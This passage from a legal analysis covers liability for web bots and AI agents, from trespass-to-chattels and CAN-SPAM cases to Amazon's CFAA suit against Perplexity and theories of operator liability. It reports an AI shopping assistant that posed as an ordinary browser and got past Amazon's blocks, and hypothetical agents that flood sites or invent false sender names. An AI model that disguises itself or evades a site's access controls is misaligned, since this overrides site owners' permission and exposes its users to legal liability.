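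eBay put its loss over ten months at between $45,323 and $61,804, which it calculated as a proportional share of what its whole system cost. Judge Whyte found this calculation flawed because eBay had not shown that the robot had added anything to its costs. He also rejected eBay's comparison with an army of 100,000 robots entering a competitor's shop each day to check prices. For the comparison to work, he wrote, the robots would have to be invisible and make up fewer than two in every hundred customers.

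Whyte nevertheless ruled for eBay, largely because letting Bidder's Edge continue would give other auction search sites a reason to crawl eBay in the same way. By eBay's figure, twenty more robots of that size would have added about 31% to the requests from everyone else. The combined load could slow the site, shut it down or destroy data, and customers would leave. Courts find it hard to value lost customers in money, so a later award of damages might not repair the harm. Whyte saw no need for eBay to wait for that harm. He barred Bidder's Edge from using robots to copy the auction database, and required eBay to post a $2 million bond in case the order proved wrong.

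This reasoning suits an injunction, since many small loads can add up to a serious one. It is a weaker basis for damages, because it makes one operator responsible for traffic that others have not yet sent.

### Why Intel lost

Kourosh Kenneth Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six mass emails over 21 months criticising how the company treated its staff. Each went to thousands of employees. He did not breach Intel's security, and he took people off his list when they asked. But he used different computers to get around Intel's blocks, and sent another mailing after the company demanded in writing that he stop. Intel dropped its claim for damages and asked only for an injunction, which the lower courts granted.

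In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the Supreme Court of California reversed the lower courts by four votes to three. Justice Werdegar, writing for the majority, distinguished land from goods. A landowner can sue over a harmless intrusion, but a horse's owner cannot sue a stranger who merely touches it. The law considers the owner sufficiently protected by the right to use reasonable force to keep strangers away.

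Unless the intruder has taken possession of the property or hurt someone, the owner must show damage to the property, a loss of quality or value, or a loss of use long enough to measure. Intel's computers had delivered the messages as designed, and Intel had no evidence that the computers ran more slowly or cost more to run.

Werdegar found such harm, or a threat of it, in the earlier cases. The dialling program had blocked telephone lines, the spam had burdened CompuServe's equipment, and eBay had faced the threat of many imitators. One passage in Whyte's opinion suggested that any unauthorised use of a server was enough, but Werdegar held that this would misstate California law. In 2000 another federal court had found too little harm in a similar claim by Ticketmaster, because the robot made very little use of the company's computers and the court saw no prospect of dozens of others joining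 in.

The requirement leaves victims to bear some losses themselves. Intel's staff had spent time reading the messages and trying to block them. Werdegar held that a company does not own its employees' time, and that it would be circular to count the effort of preventing an injury as the injury. Harm caused by a message's content belongs to other torts, such as defamation or interference with a contract. She also questioned, without deciding, whether CompuServe's lost goodwill should have counted. Someone who spends a week dealing with an unwanted program may therefore have no claim in trespass if the computer kept working, although a metered bill for wasted computing would at least be a measurable loss.

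Justice Brown, dissenting, imagined a candidate who paints a slogan in washable paint on the cars of a rival's campaign workers. She wrote that under the majority's reasoning, the rival would have no remedy unless the paint reduced the cars' mileage or market value. The rule can therefore leave out harms such as the work of cleaning the cars.

But the alternative also had drawbacks. The law professor Richard Epstein urged the court to protect servers as it protects land and predicted that owners would negotiate permission where access was useful. Mark Lemley, writing for a group of other professors, objected that people would then need advance permission from everyone they wanted to contact and from the owner of every server along the way. The majority did not resolve that dispute and left any broader rule to the legislature. Its caution made sense, because a right strong enough to stop Hamidi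 would also have covered a great deal of harmless email.

### The duties in the CAN-SPAM Act

Later that year Congress set national rules for one kind of unwanted message. The *CAN-SPAM Act of 2003* (U.S. Congress, 2003) applies mainly to email whose primary purpose is to advertise a product or service. It permits unsolicited advertising but gives senders several duties:

- The header, which shows where a message came from, must not be materially false or misleading.
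- The subject line must not mislead the reader about the contents.
- The message must give a valid postal address and, unless the recipient agreed to receive it, make clear that it is an advertisement.
- A working return address, or a similar online mechanism, must accept opt-out requests for at least 30 days.
- The sender must stop within ten business days of such a request.

Senders who break these rules commit a further violation if they use scripts to open multiple accounts for sending, or if they knowingly use addresses that a program guessed.

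A business cannot avoid these duties by hiring someone else, as it could under the contractor exception. Anyone who intentionally pays or induces another person to send a message on their behalf has also "initiated" it, and several people can be responsible for the same email. A company that only carries the message is not responsible for it. But an internet provider suing the business that paid must show that the business knew the sender was engaged in a pattern of violations or deliberately avoided finding out.

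The Act also makes a business liable when it is promoted by email with false headers, if it should have known about the promotion, expected to profit and took no reasonable step either to prevent the email or to detect and report it. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can enforce this rule.

The FTC is the main enforcer of the rest of the Act. Two other groups can also sue for a fixed sum per message when the total exceeds the actual loss.

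| Who sues | Maximum per message | Ordinary limit on the total |
|---|---|---|
| A state, for its residents | $250 | $2 million |
| An internet provider harmed by the messages | $100 for a false header, $25 for other violations | $1 million |

The limits on the total award do not apply to false headers. A court can triple the award for wilful violations, and can reduce it if the defendant had carefully put reasonable preventive measures in place. Careful operators may therefore pay less, but they are not exempt, as they would be under a negligence rule. People who merely receive spam cannot sue under the Act, though it leaves general state trespass, contract and tort law in place.

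### Whether spam decreased

Early reports conflicted on whether spam declined after the CAN-SPAM Act. In its review for Congress, *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005), the FTC found that the volume of spam had begun to fall. According to Mark (2005), in *FTC: CAN-SPAM Is Working*, the FTC admitted that better filtering might explain more of the fall than the law did. The security company MessageLabs had found that spam rose from 60% to 80% of all email in the year after the Act took effect.

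Kigerl (2009), in *CAN SPAM Act: An Empirical Analysis*, examined 2,071,965 messages sent between 1998 and 2008 to addresses set up to attract spam. He compared monthly figures from before and after the law took effect in January 2004 and found no observable effect on the volume of spam. The number of messages from American internet addresses did not change either, so the law had apparently not driven spammers abroad. Compliance fell for one of the three requirements he tested and did not improve for the other two. The compliance results are less certain than the volume figures because they came from a script that searched for words such as "unsubscribe" and classified subject lines unreliably.

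A smaller study by Grimes, which Kigerl describes, also found little compliance. Only 14.3% of the sampled messages followed the law six months after it took effect, and 5.7% did so after two years.

A later analysis was more encouraging about enforcement. Kigerl (2015), in *Spammers should be given prison sentences under the CAN SPAM Act*, studied 5.5 million messages received up to November 2013. Months with more trials and convictions tended to be followed by a month with less spam. A higher total number of days in detention was also associated with less spam, but fines had no apparent effect, perhaps because many spammers earned enough to pay them. These are correlations, so something else may have caused the changes.

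Kigerl argues that the CAN-SPAM Act was rarely enforced because the FTC was short of money and internet providers had little to gain from suing. Recipients suffered most of the harm, but the Act gave them no right to sue. He proposed giving them that right so they could enforce the rules themselves.

### A notice that robots can ignore

Website owners already had a simple way to tell robots to stay out. In 1994 Martijn Koster proposed that they put a text file called robots.txt on their sites, listing which robots should avoid which pages. Robots are supposed to read the file first and follow it, but the file cannot stop those that don't. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, published a formal version in 2022, and following it is still voluntary.

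Chang and He (2025), in *The Liabilities of Robots.txt*, found that 71 of the 200 most popular websites used a robots.txt file to tell all robots to stay out. They compare such a file to a "no trespassing" sign. Operators of robots generally know about the convention, so they can hardly claim that the owner consented. eBay used such a file, and emails from 1997 show that a founder of Bidder's Edge had discussed the convention before the company's site opened. But the file proves only a lack of consent, and after Intel's defeat, a website owner in California must also prove harm to the computer or its use.

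*Unsettled Law* (2024) similarly argues that a trespass claim would be hard to sustain unless the law recognised a right to exclude others from digital content. A company that promises to respect robots.txt and then ignores it may face a claim for deceptive trade practices.

In copyright cases, courts have disagreed about whether website owners who don't exclude robots are giving permission to copy. A federal court in Nevada treated the failure to exclude them as permission in *Field v. Google* (2006). A Belgian court refused to do so in a dispute between Google and newspaper publishers.

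Chang and He would give the file more force. They argue that a robot's operator can accept the owner's terms by taking the content, and that the owner gets traffic in return. The argument about traffic is more convincing for a search engine, which sends visitors to the site, than for a robot that only takes data.

They also propose that operators who ignore the file should be liable in negligence for harm to the owner's reputation or finances. They acknowledge that no court has directly recognised such a duty, and a claim for financial harm alone would face the usual objection to recovering pure economic loss.

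### Programs that followed instructions

In all four trespass cases, the people responsible had chosen the target and knew roughly what would happen, so no judge had to decide whether an operator was liable for something a program did unexpectedly. Ryan Bezenek ran the dialling program to find a code. Wallace's company disguised its mail to get past CompuServe's filters, and Bidder's Edge rerouted its traffic to avoid eBay's blocks. Hamidi wrote his own messages.

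Trespass to chattels requires intentional interference, which is harder to show when an operator asks an AI agent to find cheap stock and the agent chooses which sites to visit. Chang and He argue that deliberately sending out a robot is enough, even if its operator did not mean to break a site's rules, and that recklessness would also be enough. They cite *Century 21 v. Rogers* (2011), in which a Canadian court held that a company could not avoid liability simply by automating its visits. But in that case a person had visited the site before programming the robot to index it, so the decision is of little help when an agent finds the site itself.

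It is also unclear whether a website that tells only the agent to leave has warned the agent's operator. The California Court of Appeal dealt with a related problem when it held the Bezeneks liable for fraud as well as trespass. No employee of the telephone company had seen the false use of the access code, but the court treated the company's computer network as its agent "or legal equivalent", so the company had relied on the deception. A court could take the new step of applying this reasoning to operators and treat a warning to the agent as a warning to its operator. That would give operators a reason to make their agents report complaints.

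Under the CAN-SPAM Act, the FTC or a state can obtain an order to stop a violation without proving what the sender knew, but a state that wants damages must generally prove that the defendant knew about the act that broke the law, or that the circumstances implied such knowledge. If an agent invented a false sender name overnight without its operator's knowledge, the operator might have to stop the emails but owe the state nothing for those already sent. The Act would not cover the shop owner's flood of offers, because they were bids to buy stock, not advertising emails. Any specific duty to seek access or disclose the use of an agent would have to come from computer-access statutes or bot disclosure laws.

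## Permission and disclosure rules for bots, 2004 to 2026

Liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking statute, depends much more on whether a visitor had permission to enter a computer than on whether the visit harmed it. The act forbids obtaining information from a computer by intentionally accessing it without authorisation or by exceeding the authorisation given. Congress passed it in 1986 as a criminal law and later allowed victims to sue, usually only if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year.

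The reasonable cost of responding to an intrusion counts toward that threshold under the statute, which makes it easier to meet than it looks. Staff time spent tracing an unwanted program can qualify, although the Supreme Court of California had refused to count such effort when Intel sued Hamidi for trespass to chattels.

### Terms of service, withdrawn permission and public pages

Power Ventures ran a website that gathered a person's social-network accounts in one place. In December 2008 it offered $100 to each of the first 100 people who brought 100 new friends to the site, and it sent invitations through users' Facebook accounts with their consent. Facebook ordered Power in writing to stop and blocked its IP address, but Power switched addresses and continued.

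In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held Power liable only for what it did after Facebook's letter withdrawing permission. Before the letter, Power could reasonably have thought that the users' consent was enough, and breaking a site's terms of use did not by itself violate the CFAA. After the letter, users could not restore the permission Facebook had withdrawn. The court compared Power to someone who has a friend's key to a safe deposit box but arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank can throw him out, and the friend's key does not let him back in. Power eventually owed Facebook about $80,000.

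The US Supreme Court read the statute more narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. This broke department policy, but the court held that he had not exceeded his authorisation because his job gave him access to the database. Under its "gates-up-or-down" test, the court considered whether he could access that part of the computer, regardless of his purpose. In a footnote, it left open whether only technical barriers count as limits on access or whether contracts and policies can too.

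Public pages raise a different problem because anyone can read them without logging in. hiQ Labs copied public LinkedIn profiles to help employers predict which staff might leave, and continued after LinkedIn told it to stop. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit upheld a preliminary order that kept LinkedIn from blocking hiQ, reasoning that the ban on unauthorised access probably does not apply to such pages. But the trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by copying pages and using fake profiles, and hiQ agreed to a judgment of $500,000 and a permanent ban (Ropes & Gray, *Tool or Intruder*, 2026).

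Using bots on logged-in pages remained legally risky. McCarthy's *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service* reports that courts applying *Power Ventures* almost always found a violation when access involved a password at any stage and the visitor had received a letter ordering it to stop. AI shopping agents fit that pattern closely because they need the customer's account to buy anything.

### Amazon's case against Comet

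In November 2024, Perplexity, an AI search company, placed orders on Amazon for its customers through a few accounts it managed. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter to Perplexity's chief executive, gives Amazon's account of what followed. Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep AI agents out of the store until the two companies had settled terms. In August 2025, Amazon discovered that the AI assistant in Comet, Perplexity's new web browser, was logging into customers' own accounts while presenting itself as an ordinary Google Chrome browser. Perplexity refused to identify the assistant. Amazon put up a technical block, and within 24 hours a new version of Comet got past it.

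In the letter, Amazon demanded that Perplexity identify the assistant and stop evading the blocks. Amazon complained of the cost of tracing the assistant and rebuilding defences. It also cited security research showing that attackers could hijack Comet, and said that shoppers got worse service because, for example, they lost the option of adding an item to a delivery already on its way. Amazon relied on *Power Ventures* for its legal argument.

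Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, seeking damages and an injunction. Amazon argued in its complaint, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025), that trespass is just as unlawful with code as with a lockpick. A later lawsuit against OpenAI also invoked the California statute.

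Perplexity argued that its assistant acted on the user's behalf. In public it said that Amazon was denying people the right to have "an assistant or an employee" act for them, as Payments Dive reported. In court, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), it contended that none of its computers had ever entered Amazon's servers, and that any intention to enter the password-protected pages was the user's, because the assistant acted on the user's directions. Perplexity also questioned Amazon's motives. In a passage that Courthouse News' *Amazon wins block against AI-powered shopping assistant* reproduces, it pointed out that AI agents do not see advertisements and will not be persuaded to buy more.

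On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. She found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's, which was enough under *Power Ventures*. No court had previously applied that approach to AI agents, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The order barred Perplexity from sending agents into the protected parts of the store. It also required Perplexity to destroy the data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*.

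McCarthy thought the ruling was very poor. He argued that Power Ventures had copied people's data into a competing service and used their contacts to advertise itself, whereas a Comet user is just shopping. He also said Chesney had not considered whether an AI agent is more like a browser or more like a human assistant with a borrowed password. He conceded that sites have real interests in preventing fraud and in knowing when software is using customers' accounts. The factual contrast is fair, but the rule in *Power Ventures* concerned withdrawn permission, whatever the visitor's purpose. Chesney called the question close, but that precedent supported the ruling.

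### The appeal

Chesney delayed her order for a week so that Perplexity could appeal. The order never took effect, because the Ninth Circuit then paused it for the length of the appeal (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026). Groups including the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Mozilla filed briefs for Perplexity. The News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents publishers, argued that news organisations cannot survive online unless they can manage access to their content. At the hearing in June, one judge worried about the unintended consequences of applying a decades-old statute to AI, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026).

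The court vacated the injunction on 4 August. The browser on the user's own computer requests a page from Amazon, and the assistant sends screenshots of that page to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for the next step. Because Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's, the court concluded that the user is the one who "accesses" Amazon.

The assistant could not count as the intruder either. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person, and the court classed the assistant as a tool, "however advanced". The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They noted that Amazon's reading might have exposed ordinary customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access. The claim under California law failed for the same reason, even though that statute defines access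 more broadly.

The court left *Power Ventures* in place. It explained that the earlier judges had focused on authorisation and had assumed, without much analysis, that Power itself had accessed Facebook's computers.

This is a defensible reading of a criminal statute but a poor measure of responsibility, because Perplexity's servers choose the assistant's next step whichever machine sends the request. Miller (2026), in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*, expects the decision to encourage developers to run agents through users' browsers and devices. That would move legal exposure from AI companies to their customers, who usually have less money to pay a judgment.

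The court confined its decision to the word "access" and the facts before it. It did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the assistant does. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) adds that an agent with more autonomy or a more direct connection to the site could still violate both statutes.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then changed its approach with an amended complaint, reported on 21 September, that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and relies on contract law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Because the August ruling came before any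 trial and depended on how Comet's servers behave, new evidence about the servers could also revive the hacking claim.

That same weekend Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to capture customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse cannot see passwords. People who sent Muse to Amazon got a notice that an unauthorised agent had violated conditions Amazon's customers had agreed to.

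### When the customer agrees and the site does not

The August ruling decided that the customer, who is the agent's operator, is the one who enters the site. It did not decide whether the customer's permission or the site's prevails. A customer who tells an agent to buy a toaster on Amazon has given the agent permission to use the account, but under *Power Ventures* that permission does not override the site's clear withdrawal of its own permission.

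Prosecution is still unlikely. After *Van Buren*, ignoring a condition in the terms of use should not make a customer a hacker, and the appeals court clearly wanted to avoid that result. Similarly, IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* treats Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves as a contractual condition, not a limit on access. A customer who receives a personal order to stop and then evades a block faces a greater risk.

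Contract is the more immediate risk. In comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman quotes a footnote in which the court said that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms with users. Amazon could sue a customer for breach, but it would struggle to prove much loss from one purchase and could more easily close the account. Goldman is concerned that if every site's terms are enforceable, people will face many legal barriers to ordinary errands. He also finds it hard to explain why the law should ignore Amazon's clearly stated wishes.

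A business that runs an agent from its own servers has less protection than the company that supplies Comet to its users. If the agent counts as a tool, the business is the one using it to gain access, without going through a customer's browser. The business would be wise to treat a request to stop as binding for any page behind a login. If the agent chose the site by itself, the business could still argue that it did not access the site intentionally, but no court has settled that point.

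The CFAA would probably not help the rival seller recover its $5,000 computing bill. The sum just reaches the threshold, but the rival had put its agent on the marketplace to receive offers. Until the rival told the shop owner to stop, or blocked the shop owner's agent, it would be hard to call the offers unauthorised access.

### Laws aimed at bots

Legislators have also written rules for particular uses of automated software. The US Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 covers tickets, California's bot law of 2018 covers deception, and Article 50 of the EU's AI Act covers disclosure. None of them gives an injured person a straightforward claim for damages.

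| Law | Who owes the duty | Whom it protects | Can a harmed person sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOTS Act | Anyone who evades a ticket seller's controls, and some resellers | Ticket sellers and people trying to buy tickets | No. The FTC and the states enforce it |
| California's bot law | The person who uses the bot | People in California whom it deceives about a sale or a vote | Not under the law itself, but perhaps under the state's unfair competition law |
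| Article 50 | Mainly the developer, and the operator for some published content | People who deal with an AI system or see what it produces | Not for damages under the Act, but anyone can complain to a regulator |

The BOTS Act forbids getting around a security measure that a ticket seller uses to enforce its purchase limits or to keep its queue fair. It covers events open to the public at venues that hold more than 200 people. Resellers are also liable if they took part in the evasion, could control it, or should have known about it.

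Enforcement has been sparse. The FTC brought its first cases in January 2021, more than four years after the Act became law, against three New York ticket brokers. The judgments totaled more than $31 million, but the brokers could not pay that much, so the FTC settled for about $3.7 million. In August 2025 it sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland broker, alleging that the company had used thousands of Ticketmaster accounts to buy almost 380,000 tickets in about a year. Fans who missed a concert receive nothing directly from such cases. The FTC can collect civil penalties only from defendants who knew, or should be taken to have known, that their conduct was unlawful, so an operator whose agent evaded a ticket limit without being told to might have to stop but owe no penalty.

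Ticket sellers used other legal claims before the Act existed. Goldman recalls that in 2007 Ticketmaster successfully sued RMG on several legal theories over software that helped brokers grab scarce tickets. As he understood the facts, the brokers ran the software while RMG helped, for instance by spreading their requests over many internet addresses. This resembles Perplexity's arrangement with its users, and it suggests that a software supplier may lose under other laws even if it never "accesses" the site.

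Since July 2019, California's bot law has prohibited using a bot to communicate online with someone in the state while intending to mislead them about its artificial identity, in order to deceive them into a purchase or sale or to influence their vote. Operators avoid liability by clearly and conspicuously disclosing that the account is a bot. The law places the duty directly on the operator, but it covers only these two purposes, and the required intent is hard to prove. It does not cover an agent that pesters a volunteer programmer, insults a stranger, or deceives only another agent.

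The state attorney general can enforce the law through California's unfair competition statute. People who have lost money or property may also be able to sue under that statute, but only for injunctions and the return of what they paid, not for wider losses.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. When a system interacts directly with people, its developer must design it so that they learn by the first interaction that they are dealing with AI, unless that is already obvious. Developers must also put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, images, audio and video. In May 2026 EU legislators agreed to give developers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add those marks.

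Operators have narrower duties. They must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes are exempt. So if a hobbyist's agent writes to a stranger without revealing that it is an AI, the developer may have broken Article 50, but the hobbyist has not. Companies that break it face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The stranger receives none of that money, and any compensation would have to come through national tort law.

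Even if every operator complied, most victims would not know whom to sue, because the California law and the first duty in Article 50 require that people be told they are communicating with a machine, but not who runs it.

### Contracts made by software

Contract law is much clearer about who is responsible for a machine's actions. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that every US state except New York has adopted, provides that two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no human knew of or reviewed the terms. The official comments treat such a program as a tool of the person who uses it. If Heyneman's agent had accepted a sponsorship under a rule like this, he could not have got out of the deal just by showing that he was asleep.

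The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a *Model Law on Automated Contracting* in 2024 for countries that want to legislate. Unless the parties have agreed on another method, the law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. When the system does something the user could not reasonably have expected, the other party cannot rely on that action if they knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

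Singapore's highest court considered a trading program's unexpected trades in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). B2C2 used the program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off the exchange's price data, and forced sales to B2C2's program went through at about 250 times the market rate. B2C2's programmer had set that price in advance for when the program could find no market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

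The majority held Quoine to the trades. Because the programs could not know anything, the court considered what the programmer had known and intended when he wrote the software. It found that he had not been trying to exploit someone else's mistake. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest trader would have thought on seeing those prices, and would have undone the trades. The majority's method depended on software that always gives the same output for the same input. It is much less useful for an AI agent, whose programmer may never have thought about the deal.

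*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned a false statement by the airline's website chatbot. It told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The small-claims tribunal in British Columbia called this argument "remarkable" and awarded Moffatt about C$650 for the price difference, plus interest and fees.

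Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, a tort, but the airline owed him a duty of care because he was a customer. A stranger who reads a false statement that an agent posted in a forum would first have to establish that the operator owed them a duty.

The other contract rules have the same problem when the victim is an outsider. They bind a program's user without proof of carelessness because the other party relied on a deal, whereas someone whose tool injures a bystander is usually liable only if they used it carelessly or intended the harm. Attributing an agent's contracts to its operator can still help the victim a little, because an operator who accepts the benefit of the agent's purchases will find it awkward to disown the agent's other messages.

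If the rival seller's agent had accepted one of the shop owner's offers, UETA would have allowed a binding sale. The thousands of offers it rejected created no contract and no promise to keep their number reasonable. The marketplace's terms might limit automated bidding, but the shop owner would have agreed to those terms with the marketplace, not with the rival. Unless the terms let other sellers enforce them, the rival would have to persuade the marketplace to act or sue in tort for the $5,000.

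## Theories of who should pay for an autonomous agent's harm

A court that hears the rival seller's claim for its $5,000 computing bill will have to reason from principle, and scholars disagree about which principle to use. Their debate predates today's AI agents. In 2004, Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines would cause harm for which nobody could properly be held responsible.

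Matthias based his argument on control. The operator of an ordinary machine is responsible while the machine behaves as its manual describes, but if the brakes suddenly fail, people excuse the operator, who could not have controlled what happened. Matthias thought that the manufacturer and operator of a machine that learns are always in that position, because neither can predict what it will do. Society could stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept the gap in responsibility. *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2025) applies the idea to newer systems. Someone who prompts a chatbot and selects from its answers controls the result and should be held responsible for it, but no human decision leads directly to what a fully autonomous agent does.

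The argument is stronger for blame than for compensation, since Roman slave owners and modern employers have had to pay for wrongs they neither committed nor predicted. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) adds that autonomous agents often only seem to create a gap in responsibility, because people still make choices that shape what the agent does. A developer, for example, decides how much supervision to expect from users. On this view, several people could usually be held responsible for the harm, and the difficulty is choosing among them.

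### Making the agent itself liable

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for robots in the long run, so that the most sophisticated could become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. An electronic person would need money to pay for that damage. If the shop owner's agent had a fund of $1,000, the rival would collect that and bear the other $4,000 of the loss, much like a creditor of a Roman slave with a small *peculium*.

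In *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), Herbosch, a law professor at KU Leuven, objects that to make AI agents legal persons, legislators would have to define what an agent can legally do, give it property and appoint a human to represent it. Herbosch considers the last requirement especially awkward, since the main argument for personhood is that agents act without humans. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that non-human legal persons such as corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have acted through human officeholders for two thousand years, while AI agents act without them. Courts can find, question and replace these officeholders.

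Liability would also do little to make the agent careful. A developer could program an agent to protect its own money, but the agent would then have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else, as Matthew Oliver points out in a passage Kolt quotes in *Governing AI Agents*. Agency law exists largely to control such conflicts.

A fund does not require making the agent a legal person, though defenders of personhood can rightly say that a fund is better than nothing when nobody can find the operator. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) concludes that courts can attribute an agent's conduct to people, and even treat it as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without giving the agent any legal status. The European Parliament changed course in 2020 and recommended strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI systems.

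### The agent as the operator's tool

The simplest alternative is to treat whatever the agent does as the operator's own act. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) describes the agent as an instrument of whoever deploys it. The shop owner would then be treated as if they had typed and sent each of the flood of offers themselves. This prevents the operator from blaming the software, as Air Canada tried to do with its chatbot.

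But deciding whose act it was does not make the act wrongful, and the shop owner was asleep when the agent acted. Supporters of the tool theory therefore have to look for fault earlier, when the owner chose the agent and started it.

### Carelessness in choosing and supervising an agent

Herbosch gives the fullest argument that ordinary negligence law can deal with most harm by AI agents. He criticises "technological exceptionalism", the assumption that a new technology needs new law. Under his approach, a court would decide whether the operator could reasonably rely on the agent for the job, considering both the choice of agent and its supervision.

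Supervision can mean reading every output, checking only the unusual ones, or reviewing the agent's general performance. Where none of these is practical, Herbosch would have the court examine the decision to use the agent at all, and to keep using it after problems appeared. He would expect more of operators who know more. A trained professional who uses a simple tool with clear warnings would face something close to strict liability, while a member of the public with a complicated agent would be held to a lower standard. He would also make some allowance for people who watch an agent do repetitive work, because constant warnings make them less attentive.

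The claimant must still prove causation. In the earlier marketplace example, a $2 check cut the chance of a flood from 0.1% to 0.02% per task. If the shop owner skipped the check and a flood followed, there is an 80% chance that the check would have prevented it, which meets the usual test of "more likely than not". A weaker check that only cut the risk to 0.06% would have prevented 40% of floods, so the rival would lose under that test even if skipping the check was careless. Some American courts award damages in medical cases for a lost chance of recovery, and Herbosch suggests using similar rules more widely. The rival might then receive 40% of its loss, or $2,000.

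The duty of care is a greater obstacle. Herbosch acknowledges that people who deploy AI agents have no general duty to everyone the agent may affect. American law does recognise a general duty to avoid creating risks of physical harm, but a computing bill is a financial loss. A stranger who sued over such a bill could therefore lose before the court considered how the operator had supervised the agent.

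Herbosch's own economic analysis shows this result is unsatisfactory. Victims who did not know an agent was involved could not have protected themselves, so leaving the loss with them does not make anyone safer. He would make developers strictly liable for much of this harm, partly by treating poor training data as a manufacturing defect. However, product liability also usually excludes purely financial loss. Courts could adopt negligence with the least change to existing law, but it would therefore keep most of the existing gaps.

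### Rules that depend on intention

Unlike negligence, many rules require an intention to cause harm. Trespass to chattels requires intentional interference, and a public figure who sues for defamation in the United States must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A business could escape such rules by replacing a person with software that has no intentions.

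Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose two ways to assign liability when an AI agent has no intentions. Courts could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, as they sometimes do with people. Or they could hold the people behind the program to an objective standard of conduct, such as reasonable care. Ayres and Balkin argue that nobody should owe a lower duty of care merely because they used an AI agent instead of a human.

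On the marketplace, the presumption could establish the intent that a trespass claim requires. The rival would still have to prove that the flood harmed its computer or took away its use for a substantial time.

The main objection concerns free speech. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court required prosecutors in threat cases to prove something about the speaker's state of mind, because people who fear punishment for honest mistakes may stay silent. Ayres and Balkin reply that software has no such fear and no political liberty to protect. That is true of the agent, but its operator may post less if every mistake could lead to a lawsuit. Their reply is therefore more convincing for spending, bidding and breaking into computers than for political speech.

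An objective standard also does not settle who must meet it. Ayres and Balkin divide the duties by role. In their view, designers should test their systems, build in safeguards and warn users. Users should take care with their instructions and with what they publish. Anyone who hosts an AI program for others should make it reasonably safe in ordinary use.

### The agent as an employee

Anat Lior and Mihailis Diamantis would not require the victim to prove that the operator was careless. In *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), Lior compares AI systems to products, animals, slaves and electronic persons, and concludes that the best comparison is with a human agent whose principal pays for the agent's wrongs. In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), Diamantis would treat an algorithm as a company's employee if the company has substantial control over it and gains substantial benefits from it. He warns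 that companies could otherwise reduce their liability by automating jobs.

The analogy to employers' liability runs into the rule that employers are liable only for wrongs their employees commit, because software cannot legally commit a wrong. Herbosch considers talk of vicarious liability for AI as misplaced as talk of electronic persons. The best reply combines the analogy with Ayres and Balkin's objective standard. A court would decide whether the flood of offers would have been a tort if a human buyer had sent it, and if so, the shop owner would pay. That would be a new rule, but the court would not have to attribute a guilty mind to the software.

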